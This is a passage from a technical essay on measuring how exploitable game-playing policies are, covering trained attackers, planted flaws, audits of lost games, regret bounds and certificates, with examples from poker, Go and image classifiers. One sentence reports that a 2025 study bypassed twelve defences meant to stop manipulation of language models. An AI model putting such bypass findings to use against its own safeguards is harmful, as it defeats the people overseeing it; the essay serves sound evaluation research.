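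A perfect policy is a poor target for calibrating an attacker, however. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against exact equilibrium policies in two small random games, then used the same kind of attacker in six two-player video games. In the small games, a best response would have won 0.296 and 0.131. The trained attackers averaged 0.269 and 0.049 over 1,000 games, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04. The first shortfall is small enough to be noise, and the second is about twice its standard error.

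The paper concludes from a test against perfect play that the attacker approximates a best response very well. But perfect play has no weakness to find, so the test only shows that the attacker makes few mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker that moves at random would pass. Comparing the attacker with exact best responses to the flawed neural-network policies in the same small games would have been a much better test, but the paper reports only learned estimates for those policies.

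Calibration targets should also differ from the ones used to develop the attacker. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to exploit opponents by studying earlier hands against them. They tested it on hand-made opponents from its training and on new ones, and computed exactly what a best response would win from each. Dividing the program's average winnings by the average best-response winnings gives these shares:

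| Game | Opponents | Program's winnings per hand | Best response | Share won by program | Share won by perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | From training | 0.38 | 0.41 | 94% | 19% |
| Kuhn | New | 0.10 | 0.20 | 49% | 19% |
| Leduc | From training | 1.10 | 1.53 | 72% | 27% |
| Leduc | New | 1.16 | 1.92 | 60% | 28% |

Some of the shortfall comes from having to identify the opponent, which an attacker trained against one fixed target doesn't need to do. The new Kuhn opponents also include two that play almost perfectly. Still, an evaluator who calibrated only on the training opponents would be too optimistic. The last column is a useful baseline because perfect play, which isn't designed to exploit anyone, still wins a fifth to a quarter of the maximum.

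Averages can hide changes against individual targets. Murgoci and colleagues note that their program's winnings from the new Kuhn poker opponents look flat during training, although its average share of the maximum possible winnings rises. Gains against barely exploitable opponents hardly affect an average measured in chips, so evaluators should report the share won from each target separately.

With KataGo, more search made the target harder to model as well as harder to beat, and solved games could also help separate these effects. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) computed exact exploitability for searching programs in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice at several search budgets. Running a learned attacker against the same programs would show how much of any drop in the attacker's score came from a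 real improvement in the target.

An attacker that fails in a solved game needs fixing before anyone uses it in a larger one. Success in the solved game is weaker evidence about how the attacker will do in the larger one. Rudolph and colleagues point out that playing a small game well depends on precision in a few recurring situations, while playing a large game well requires handling situations the program has never seen. They were discussing how to train policies, but the same difference applies to a trained attacker.

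### Planting known flaws

To test the attacker at full size, an evaluator can damage the target on purpose:

1. Copy the target and choose a trigger, such as a sequence of moves or a type of position.
2. Make the copy blunder whenever the trigger occurs.
3. Write a scripted attacker that aims for the trigger, and measure how much it wins.
4. Train the usual attacker against the copy, without telling whoever runs the training what the flaw is.

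If the trained attacker wins less than the script against the damaged copy, it is not a best response to that copy, and the difference is a lower bound on its exploitability gap there. This shows what kind of weakness the attacker can miss, though it doesn't prove that the attacker missed anything in the original target.

Each copy should have only one planted flaw, because an attacker that is already winning with one flaw may stop searching for others. The flaws should vary in how many exact moves they require and how often they come up in ordinary play. A single recovery rate would be misleading because random games uncover a four-move trap far more easily than a six-move one, as in the earlier example with ten choices per move.

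Some of the hand-made opponents in *AlphaExploitem* have obvious flaws. One Leduc player bets or raises in the second round 80% of the time without a pair, but only 10% of the time with one. It loses 3.21 per hand to a best response, and the pattern is visible within a few hands. The rare blunders that Li and Huang's program failed to confirm in 800 hands are a harder test.

Research on image classifiers provides good evidence that planted flaws can expose weak evaluations. Attacks in that field search for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the classifier mislabels. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) modified classifiers so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example, then tested whether attacks could find it. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack from the original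 evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that had broken the defences passed.

Even if the search recovers every planted flaw, it may miss kinds of flaw that the evaluator didn't think to plant. For example, few people would have thought to make a Go program misjudge circular groups before the cyclic attack revealed that weakness.

### Varying the model, the search and the training

Once the attacker has a score against the real target, the evaluator can improve one part of the attack at a time and see whether the score rises. The evaluator can use a more accurate opponent model, run more simulations per move or train on more games, and each change tests one term in the earlier breakdown of the exploitability gap. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, the old estimate was too low by about that amount. If the score is still rising at the largest available budget,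 the new estimate is probably too low as well.

Changing one part at a time can miss errors that occur together. Suppose a trap works only if the attacker searches far enough ahead to see it and also predicts the target's blunder. Its scores might be:

| | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Rough opponent model | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate opponent model | 0 | 0.6 |

An evaluator who starts with the short search and the rough model will find nothing by improving only the search or only the model. At least one run should therefore improve everything at once.

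Ding and colleagues trained attackers against their video-game policies for 10,000 games, then repeated the test with 50,000 games for the policies that had looked hardest to exploit. In Double Dunk, a basketball game with two players per team, the longer training exposed weaknesses in policies that had seemed robust. In four other games, the policies remained hard to exploit.

Their boxing game shows why a flat curve can be misleading. Some policies learned to hide in a corner, where an ordinary opponent might never reach them. An attacker could make no progress until it found a way to touch the hiding boxer, but then it quickly learned to exploit the policy heavily. An evaluator who stopped during the flat part would have reported that the policy was robust.

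A plateau in the attacker's score is convincing only if it covers a large increase in budget. An attacker looking for the six-move trap by random play has a 37% chance of missing it after a million games, so its score could easily stay flat while the evaluator raises the budget from 100,000 games to a million. *Beyond Reasoning* measured its attackers every 5,000 training steps and averaged the last ten measurements. Those ten cover only the final 5% of a million-step run, so even if they were flat, they wouldn't show what an attacker could find in ten million steps.

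The evaluator needs to run training several times at each budget, and the same number of times at every budget. Otherwise the best score may rise simply because the evaluator made more attempts at one budget than at another.

### Looking for impossible orderings

The estimate is too low if the attacker's scores would be impossible for a best response. A best response can't do worse when it has more legal actions, so LBR revealed a problem when it did worse with its largest set of bets than with a smaller one. A best response also can't win less than the game value, or less than any other attacker wins against the same target.

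A copy of the target is one such attacker. If the players swap seats, a copy breaks even on average, so an attacker that scores lower has failed to find a best response. Ding and colleagues report several negative scores in symmetric games, the lowest being −74.57 points in boxing, against a policy from their own method. The attacker would have scored about 75 points more by copying its opponent, so the exploitability gap was at least that large, apart from sampling error.

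The paper acknowledges that these attackers were weaker than a best response. It also takes the negative scores as a sign that the policies are extremely hard to exploit, but the scores show only that this attack failed badly.

An evaluator with several targets can play every attacker against every target without training anything new. In this made-up example, each entry is the attacker's average winnings:

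| Attacker trained against | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

If the evaluator looks only at the attacker trained against each target, B seems safest, with an estimate of 0.12. But the attacker trained against C does better against A and B than their own attackers do. The best available estimates are therefore 0.35 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C, so C now seems safest. A similar table for the nine rounds of KataGo training revealed several poor attackers.

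Ordering checks have a longer history in image classification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed warning signs that a defence only seems robust because it disrupts the attacker's search. Two of these signs are a one-step attack beating one that takes many steps, and an attack without access to the classifier's internals beating one with access. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit. The equivalent in a game is an attacker that can't reliably beat a player who moves at random. Seven of the nine defences they studied had the problem, and their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

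*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) turned such checks into detailed advice, but weak evaluations continued. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini et al., 2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though their designers had tried to tailor attacks to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) then bypassed twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Its attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them, while most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

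Scores in a sensible order are only weak reassurance, because attackers with the same blind spot can be perfectly consistent with each other.

### Auditing lost games

The attacker may have missed wins in the games it lost. Experts found several such misses in the KataGo study, and a deeper search or an exact endgame solver can also find them. The auditor should pick lost games at random and look in each for the last position from which the attacker could have forced a win. Rerunning the attacker from that position with a better opponent model, and then with a longer search, helps to identify why it missed the win.

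Suppose an attacker wins 600 of 1,000 games, and an audit of 50 of its 400 losses finds a missed forced win in 10. That suggests about 80 missed wins in all 400 losses, which would raise the win rate from 60% to 68% and the lower bound on exploitability from 0.20 to 0.36. With only 50 audited games, the 95% interval for the share of losses with a missed win runs from about 10% to 34%, so the corrected win rate could be from 64% to 73%. To measure the corrected score, the evaluator has to repair the attacker, for instance by letting the solver take over in provably won positions, and play new games.

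In games with hidden cards, the evaluator must judge the attacker's decisions by what it knew at the time. A call that loses to an unlikely hand may still have been correct. The last betting round of poker is easiest to audit because no more cards are coming. The evaluator can query the target policy for how it would play each hand it might hold, then compute the best response from that point on. An attacker that uses this calculation in the last round still gives a valid lower bound, and the increase over the old score shows how much its last-round mistakes had lowered the estimate.

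An audit for forced wins misses positions that the attacker would lose against perfect play but could win because this target would blunder. To find those, the evaluator can go back to positions in games the attacker lost, try moves that the attacker rejected, and play them out against the real target. The audit still covers only positions near the attacker's usual play, so it can easily miss a winning line that starts from an opening the attacker never chooses.

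### Using attackers that fail in different ways

An evaluator needs attackers that work differently from one another to find weaknesses that one attack method misses. Training ten copies of the same attacker protects mainly against bad luck in training. In image classification, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They tested more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower robustness than the original papers reported, often by more than 10%.

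*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for games with thousands of players, tests a policy with three attackers. Each attacker controls one player while everyone else follows the policy. Two of them learn with REINFORCE and PPO, standard algorithms that make rewarded actions more likely, and the third looks one step ahead with a value function. All three train on 50,000 games, and the paper reports the highest score as a lower bound.

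Using three attackers is better than using one, but REINFORCE and PPO are closely related, and neither learns much if it never wins. The third attacker depends on its value function for everything beyond the next step. None of the three searches several moves ahead using the target's real policy.

Each score in the paper comes from 1,000 games, so picking the best of three equally good attackers would inflate the result by about 0.027 standard deviations of a single game's payoff, which matters only for a near-perfect policy.

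For poker, *OpenHoldem* offers local best response (LBR) and a trained attacker, which make a good pair because their weaknesses differ. A person who has studied the target would be a useful third attacker. The attacker pool should also include strong ordinary opponents, such as the older version of KataGo that did best against the hardened one.

If a new kind of attacker scores higher, the old estimate was too low. If several different methods reach similar scores, that is some evidence, but not proof, that little remains to find. Their agreement is stronger evidence if each has also recovered planted flaws that the others missed.

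### What a confidence interval covers

Suppose an attacker wins none of $n$ independent games. If its true win rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest win rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If an attacker wins none of 50 games, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it wins less than about 6% of the time. This bound doesn't apply to other attackers, or even to the same attacker after more training. For example, the cyclic attacker won none of 50 games against the hardened KataGo, but beat it often after fine-tuning.

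The same formula applies to training runs and planted flaws, with a different meaning each time:

| Result | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No wins in 50 games | This attacker wins less than 5.8% of games |
| No wins in 1,000 games | This attacker wins less than 0.3% of games |
| No exploit found in 5 training runs | A run of this kind succeeds less than 45% of the time |
| No exploit found in 20 training runs | A run of this kind succeeds less than 14% of the time |
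| All 10 planted flaws found | The attacker finds more than 74% of flaws of this kind |

Playing more games reduces only the uncertainty about a particular attacker's win rate. An evaluator who trains one attacker and plays a million games with it knows that win rate very precisely, but has only one run as evidence of what the training method can find. It would take 59 independent training runs, all of them failures, to show with 95% confidence that a run succeeds less than 5% of the time.

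The games also have to be independent. If both programs always choose the same move in the same position, 50 games of Go from the empty board may all be identical. The evaluator then needs to vary the opening positions or add some randomness to the attacker's play.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a policy's exploitability should give:

- the exact target, including its search budget and whether its memory resets between games;
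- the score on fresh games, with its confidence interval, labelled as a lower bound and as either exploitability or NashConv;
- the attacker's legal actions, opponent model, search budget and training games, and the number of training runs, including the failed ones;
- the share of the exact value that the attacker found in solved games, for each target separately;
- how many planted flaws it found, and how many exact moves each required;
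- how the score changed with a better opponent model, more search, more training, and all three together;
- the scores of every other attacker tried, including a copy of the target;
- how many lost games the evaluators audited, and in how many they found a missed win;
- where other researchers can get the frozen target to try attackers of their own.

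## Can the weakness that a search missed be bounded from above?

Failed attacks alone can't give an upper bound on exploitability, however many there are. Suppose two targets play identically in every position that the attacks reached, but one blunders in a position that no attack reached. Every attack scores the same against both, so the evaluator can't tell from the scores which target is safe. In the six-move trap with ten choices per move, an evaluator could try 999,999 of the million sequences, lose every time, and still face a target that loses to the one left untried.

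If the rules of the game limit payoffs, the highest possible payoff is an upper bound on what any attacker can achieve. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, point out that sampling is hopeless without such a limit, because an enormous payoff may lie in a branch too rare to have been sampled. To establish a tighter bound, the evaluator needs a proof that covers every legal attacker, including those nobody has tried.

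### Computing the best response exactly

An exact best response leaves no gap at all. Limit hold'em was out of reach until Johanson and colleagues made four changes to the usual walk through the game tree:

1. **Walk the public tree.** The program moves through the game as a spectator would see it, with no private cards visible. At each point it handles all 1,326 possible private hands together, so it looks up the target's probabilities once instead of once per attacker hand. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
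2. **Sort the hands at the end.** Once all the shared cards are out, each player may hold any of 1,081 pairs, and comparing every pair with every other takes over a million steps. If the hands are in order of strength, running totals give the probability that the target's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. The program then subtracts the hands that contain either of the attacker's cards, and adds back the one hand that it has subtracted twice. This part became 7.7 times faster.
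3. **Merge equivalent suits.** Treating hands that differ only by an interchange of suits as one makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the target also plays those hands identically.
4. **Split the work.** The tree breaks into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve.

Each part took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors. Bowling and colleagues checked the method against small games and against independent calculations for simple hold'em policies. These checks matter because a programming error could make an "exact" value too low, just as a poor attack would.

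The method becomes impractical when the game is large or the target is slow. No-limit hold'em has about $2\times10^{147}$ times as many decision points as limit hold'em. Even in limit hold'em, a target that takes one second per decision would need over 400,000 years of computing to cover the $1.4\times10^{13}$ decision points left after merging suits. The five games that Rudolph and colleagues released are small enough for exact calculation, but Go and chess are not.

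### Guarantees from regret

Some training methods come with an upper bound that needs no attacker. Let two players train against each other for $T$ rounds, using policies $\sigma_1^t$ and $\sigma_2^t$ in round $t$. Player 1's regret is how much more it would have won in total with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight:

$$R_1=\max_{\sigma_1'}\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2^t)-u_1(\sigma_1^t,\sigma_2^t)\big].$$

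Player 2's regret $R_2$ has the same form. Now let $\bar\sigma_1$ and $\bar\sigma_2$ be the average policies over all rounds. Playing against player 2's sequence of policies earns the same on average as playing against $\bar\sigma_2$. So if we add the two regrets and divide by $T$, the payoffs actually earned cancel, because the game is zero-sum. What remains is

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\bar\sigma_2)+\max_{\sigma_2'}u_2(\bar\sigma_1,\sigma_2').$$

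The right-hand side is the NashConv of the average policies. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, NashConv is at most $2\varepsilon$ and exploitability at most $\varepsilon$.

Finding the maximum in $R_1$ is a best-response problem. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR avoids this problem by keeping a separate regret for every action at every information set. The player's total regret is at most the sum of the largest positive regrets at each information set. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a player with the rock-heavy policy (rock 0.5, paper 0.25, scissors 0.25) faces an opponent who plays paper. The policy earns −0.25 on average, so the regrets are −0.75 for rock, 0.25 for paper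 and 1.25 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses paper with probability 1/6 and scissors with probability 5/6.

With $|\mathcal I|$ information sets for the player, at most $|A|$ actions at each and a payoff range of $\Delta$, the average regret is at most

$$\frac{|\mathcal I|\,\Delta\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T}.$$

This worst-case formula is far too loose for large games. In limit hold'em, where neither player can lose more than 24 big blinds per hand, the formula requires about $3\times10^{35}$ rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.001 big blinds. Bowling and colleagues instead ran a faster variant of the algorithm on a cluster of 200 machines and measured the exploitability of the resulting program, Cepheus, with an exact best response. It is 0.986 mbb/h, according to Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)*.

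They had set 1 mbb/h as the target because a lifetime of poker couldn't reliably tell such a policy from a perfect one. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, luck alone would hide an edge of about

$$1.64\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}}\approx0.001\text{ big blinds.}$$

Neural networks weaken the guarantee. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, by Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), a network predicts the regrets instead of storing one for each information set. With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the paper's bound on average regret after unlimited training is

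$$4\,|\mathcal I|\sqrt{|A|\,\varepsilon_L},$$

where $\varepsilon_L$ is how far the network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest error possible. More rounds of training don't remove this term. The researchers tested the method on a shortened version of hold'em with over a billion information sets, using a network of 98,948 parameters. If half of the information sets belong to each player and there are three actions, limiting the average regret to 1% of the payoff range would require an excess error below about $10^{-23}$. No network of this kind comes close. The method still outperformed the leading earlier neural method, so the bound says very little about how good the policy is.

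A second network, which learns the average policy, adds its own error. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) avoids this by keeping the regret networks from earlier rounds and drawing one of them for each game. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and Wright, 2019) derives bounds that include the approximation error for several ways of turning predicted regrets into probabilities. In the paper's experiments, the usual rule did better when the error was small, but an exponential rule (softmax) sometimes beat it when the error was large.

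A theoretical guarantee doesn't mean that a neural method produces safer policies in practice. Across 7,000 training runs with exact measurement, Rudolph and colleagues found that neural methods built on CFR and similar algorithms did no better than ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

The guarantee also covers only the game in which the players trained. Most older poker programs trained in a game simplified by card abstraction. Johanson and colleagues found that six such programs from the 2010 competition, all designed for perfect play, were exploitable for 135 to 422 mbb/h in the real game. As training continued, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose.

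Giving the winner a 4% bonus during training produced another sign of the mismatch. The resulting policy no longer solved the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game was 261 mbb/h, compared with 267 without the bonus. An evaluator therefore can't get an upper bound for the real game from the regret in a simplified one.

### Giving the attacker more than the rules allow

A relaxation makes the attacker's problem easier by allowing illegal attackers as well as legal ones. The best attacker in the larger set wins at least as much as the best legal one, so its payoff is an upper bound on what a legal attacker can win. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who sees the other player's move before choosing wins 1 per game, so the relaxed bound for the rock-heavy target is 1, although its exploitability is 0.25. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs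 via information relaxation duality*, explain that such bounds are often weak because knowing the future is often very valuable.

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, tighten the bound by penalizing the attacker for using the extra information. The penalty must average zero for every legal attacker, so it leaves their average reward unchanged. The best illegal attacker therefore still does at least as well as the best legal one after the penalty.

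In rock-paper-scissors, let $u(a,w)$ be the attacker's payoff from action $a$ when the target plays $w$, and $\bar u(a)$ its average over the target's moves. One valid penalty is

$$z(a,w)=k\,[u(a,w)-\bar u(a)],$$

where $k$ sets its strength. It takes back a share of the attacker's luck. An attacker who can't see $w$ has no luck on average and pays nothing. One who can see $w$ picks the action with the highest $u(a,w)-z(a,w)$.

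| Strength of the penalty ($k$) | Upper bound for the rock-heavy target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

At full strength, seeing the move is worthless and the bound equals the true exploitability.

In a longer game, the penalty at each step is the difference between the guessed value of the next position and the average guessed value over all the positions that could have come next. If the guesses equal the true values against this target, the bound is exact. Poor guesses loosen the bound but don't invalidate it, so an evaluator could take the guesses from a trained attacker's value network without having to trust the network.

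The averages, however, must come from the real target. Suppose the evaluator computes $\bar u$ from the faulty copy used earlier, which plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. At full strength, the supposed upper bound is then 0.1, below the true value of 0.25.

*Information Relaxations and Dynamic Zero-Sum Games* (Haugh and Wang, 2014) applied the method to best responses. In its first example, the players choose a row and a column of a payoff table, and chance then sends them to one of two further tables. Perfect play is worth 5, and a best response to the fixed policy being tested wins 5.6, so the policy's exploitability is 0.6. The true values of the two later tables are 10 and −10, but Haugh and Wang built the penalty from guesses of 8 and −8. From 10,000 simulations, they got an upper bound of 5.82 on the best response's value, with a standard error of 0.02,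 which gives a bound of 0.82 on exploitability.

The second example is a game between a manufacturer who dumps waste at one of ten sites each night and an inspector who tries to catch it. The payoff is the number of nights until the manufacturer has to close. When both players chose sites at random, the calculation gave a lower bound of 128.8 on the game value and an upper bound of 365.5. The difference, about 237 nights, is an upper bound on the sum of the two policies' exploitabilities. After two rounds of improvement the bounds were very tight, partly because the penalties were better and partly because the policies had improved.

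Both games were small enough to solve exactly. In poker, an evaluator could reveal all of the target's cards and the coming shared cards, or only some of them, which gives a tighter bound. But the relaxed problem has to be easy to solve. In Go, the relaxation changes nothing against a program that always plays the same move in the same position, because there is no hidden information to reveal and nothing random to foresee. The evaluator still has to search an enormous number of move sequences.

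Relaxed bounds could also help an ordinary attack. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) computes them for arbitrary sub-problems. If the upper bound for a branch is lower than what the attacker already wins elsewhere, the search can skip that branch without missing a better attack.

### Leaving branches unexplored

A different relaxation assumes that the attacker gets the highest possible payoff in every unexplored branch. The evaluator then computes a best response in only the explored part of the game. Zhang and Sandholm call an explored part together with a pair of policies a certificate. Checking a certificate takes time proportional to its size, not the size of the full game.

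This works when the target rarely enters the unexplored branches. Suppose the target makes 20 decisions and plays its favourite move 99% of the time at each. If the evaluator explores only the lines in which it always does so, the chance of leaving them is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx0.18.$$

The upper bound is therefore too high by at most 18% of the payoff range. But the explored part must include every choice the attacker could make, which is still $10^{20}$ sequences if the attacker has ten choices at each of 20 moves.

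Zhang and Sandholm searched for certificates that prove perfect play in small card games. The last column gives each certificate's size after they removed parts that were unnecessary for the proof.

| Game | Positions | Share explored | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, second player sees the bid | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
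| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

These savings are large but far from enough for no-limit hold'em, where 1% of the decision points would still be about $10^{160}$. In games without chance or hidden information, a perfectly ordered search can prove its result by examining roughly the square root of the number of positions. Schmid also calls the policy from such a pruned search a small certificate. With hidden information, a small certificate may not exist, as Zhang and Sandholm prove for a repeated coin-matching game in which only one player learns the other's past choices.

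Their algorithm could also choose policies that are easy to certify, but an evaluator can't choose the target policy. The researchers leave open how to find the smallest certificate for a given policy.

If the evaluator can only play games and watch, the probabilities are uncertain too. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, add a margin at every chance event. After $t$ games, for an event with $m$ outcomes that has come up $n$ times, the margin as a share of the payoff range is

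$$\sqrt{\frac{m\log 2+\log(2t^2C)}{2n}}$$

in a two-player game with $C$ chance events explored so far. For a two-way event seen 1,000 times in 10,000 games, with 100 such events, it is about 11%. Since a fixed target's moves count as chance events from the attacker's side, the same approach could bound a best response to a program whose probabilities the evaluator can't read.

The method gave nontrivial bounds in two small games after fewer plays than the games have positions (54,421 and 166,366). "Nontrivial" means only that the bound was below the full payoff range. The bounds shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays, and the paper proves that no method of this kind can do fundamentally better.

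### Certificates for neural-network policies

A certificate for a neural network may cover a much narrower class of attackers than exploitability does. A common example is attackers who slightly alter what the policy observes, as in the robot experiments described earlier.

Adding random noise to the policy's observations gives a simple certificate of this kind. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the attacker may shift each observation by at most a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The altered and unaltered observations then have a total variation distance of at most 0.04, whatever the network does with them. If the policy remembers only noisy observations and makes ten decisions, its average payoff can fall by at most

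$$1-(1-0.04)^{10}\approx34\%$$

of the payoff range.

That bound does not cover an opponent who makes legal moves. Placing a single Go stone changes an input from 0 to 1. Covering that change under the same guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of 10, which would make the board unreadable.

The total-variation bound from the section on learned copies can give an upper bound on exploitability if the evaluator has an exact best response to the copy and knows that the copy is within $\varepsilon$ of the target at every decision. Rounding the target's probabilities produces a copy with a known $\varepsilon$. With three actions and probabilities rounded to the nearest thousandth, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.00075, so over ten decisions the target's exploitability exceeds the copy's by at most 0.75% of the payoff range.

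A trained copy has no such built-in limit, and testing can't establish one. Even if a million random positions show no error above $\varepsilon$, the error could still exceed $\varepsilon$ in about three of every million positions, and an attacker may be able to steer every game into those.

### Reporting an interval

An evaluator with both kinds of result can report an interval. The lower end is the weakness found by the best attack, minus its margin of error, and the upper end comes from a proof. If the proof uses simulation, its margin of error is added to the upper end. If each end has a 5% chance of being wrong, both are right with at least 90% probability.

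| Target | Lower end | Upper end | Basis of the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-heavy target, attacked only with rock | 0 | 1 | Attacker sees the move |
| The same, with a half-strength penalty | 0 | 0.53 | Penalised relaxation |
| Cepheus (mbb/h) | 0.986 | 0.986 | Exact best response |
| The later copy of Slumbot (mbb/h) | 1,637 | 200,000 | The target's whole stack |
| KataGo, May 2024, 4,096 visits | about 0.5 | 1 | Highest possible score |

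The last two rows are typical of large games. The upper end of Slumbot's interval is more than a hundred times the lower end, because the only upper bound available is that a player with 200 big blinds can't lose more than 200 per hand. KataGo's upper end would be no different if nobody had ever attacked it.

Zhang and Sandholm's zero-sum certificates bound NashConv, so an upper bound taken from one has to be halved before it is compared with a lower bound given as exploitability. The report should also state which attackers the upper bound covers. For example, the exact best response to the poker program without card abstraction covered only attackers limited to four actions, and LBR won far more when it had more actions to choose from.

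An evaluator can sometimes tell which of two policies is safer even when the bounds on one are loose. If policy A's exploitability lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and policy B's between 0.3 and 1, A is safer. Showing this requires only a proof that A's exploitability is at most 0.2 and an attack that gains at least 0.3 against B. If A's upper bound were also 1, no number of failed attacks on A could show that it is safer.
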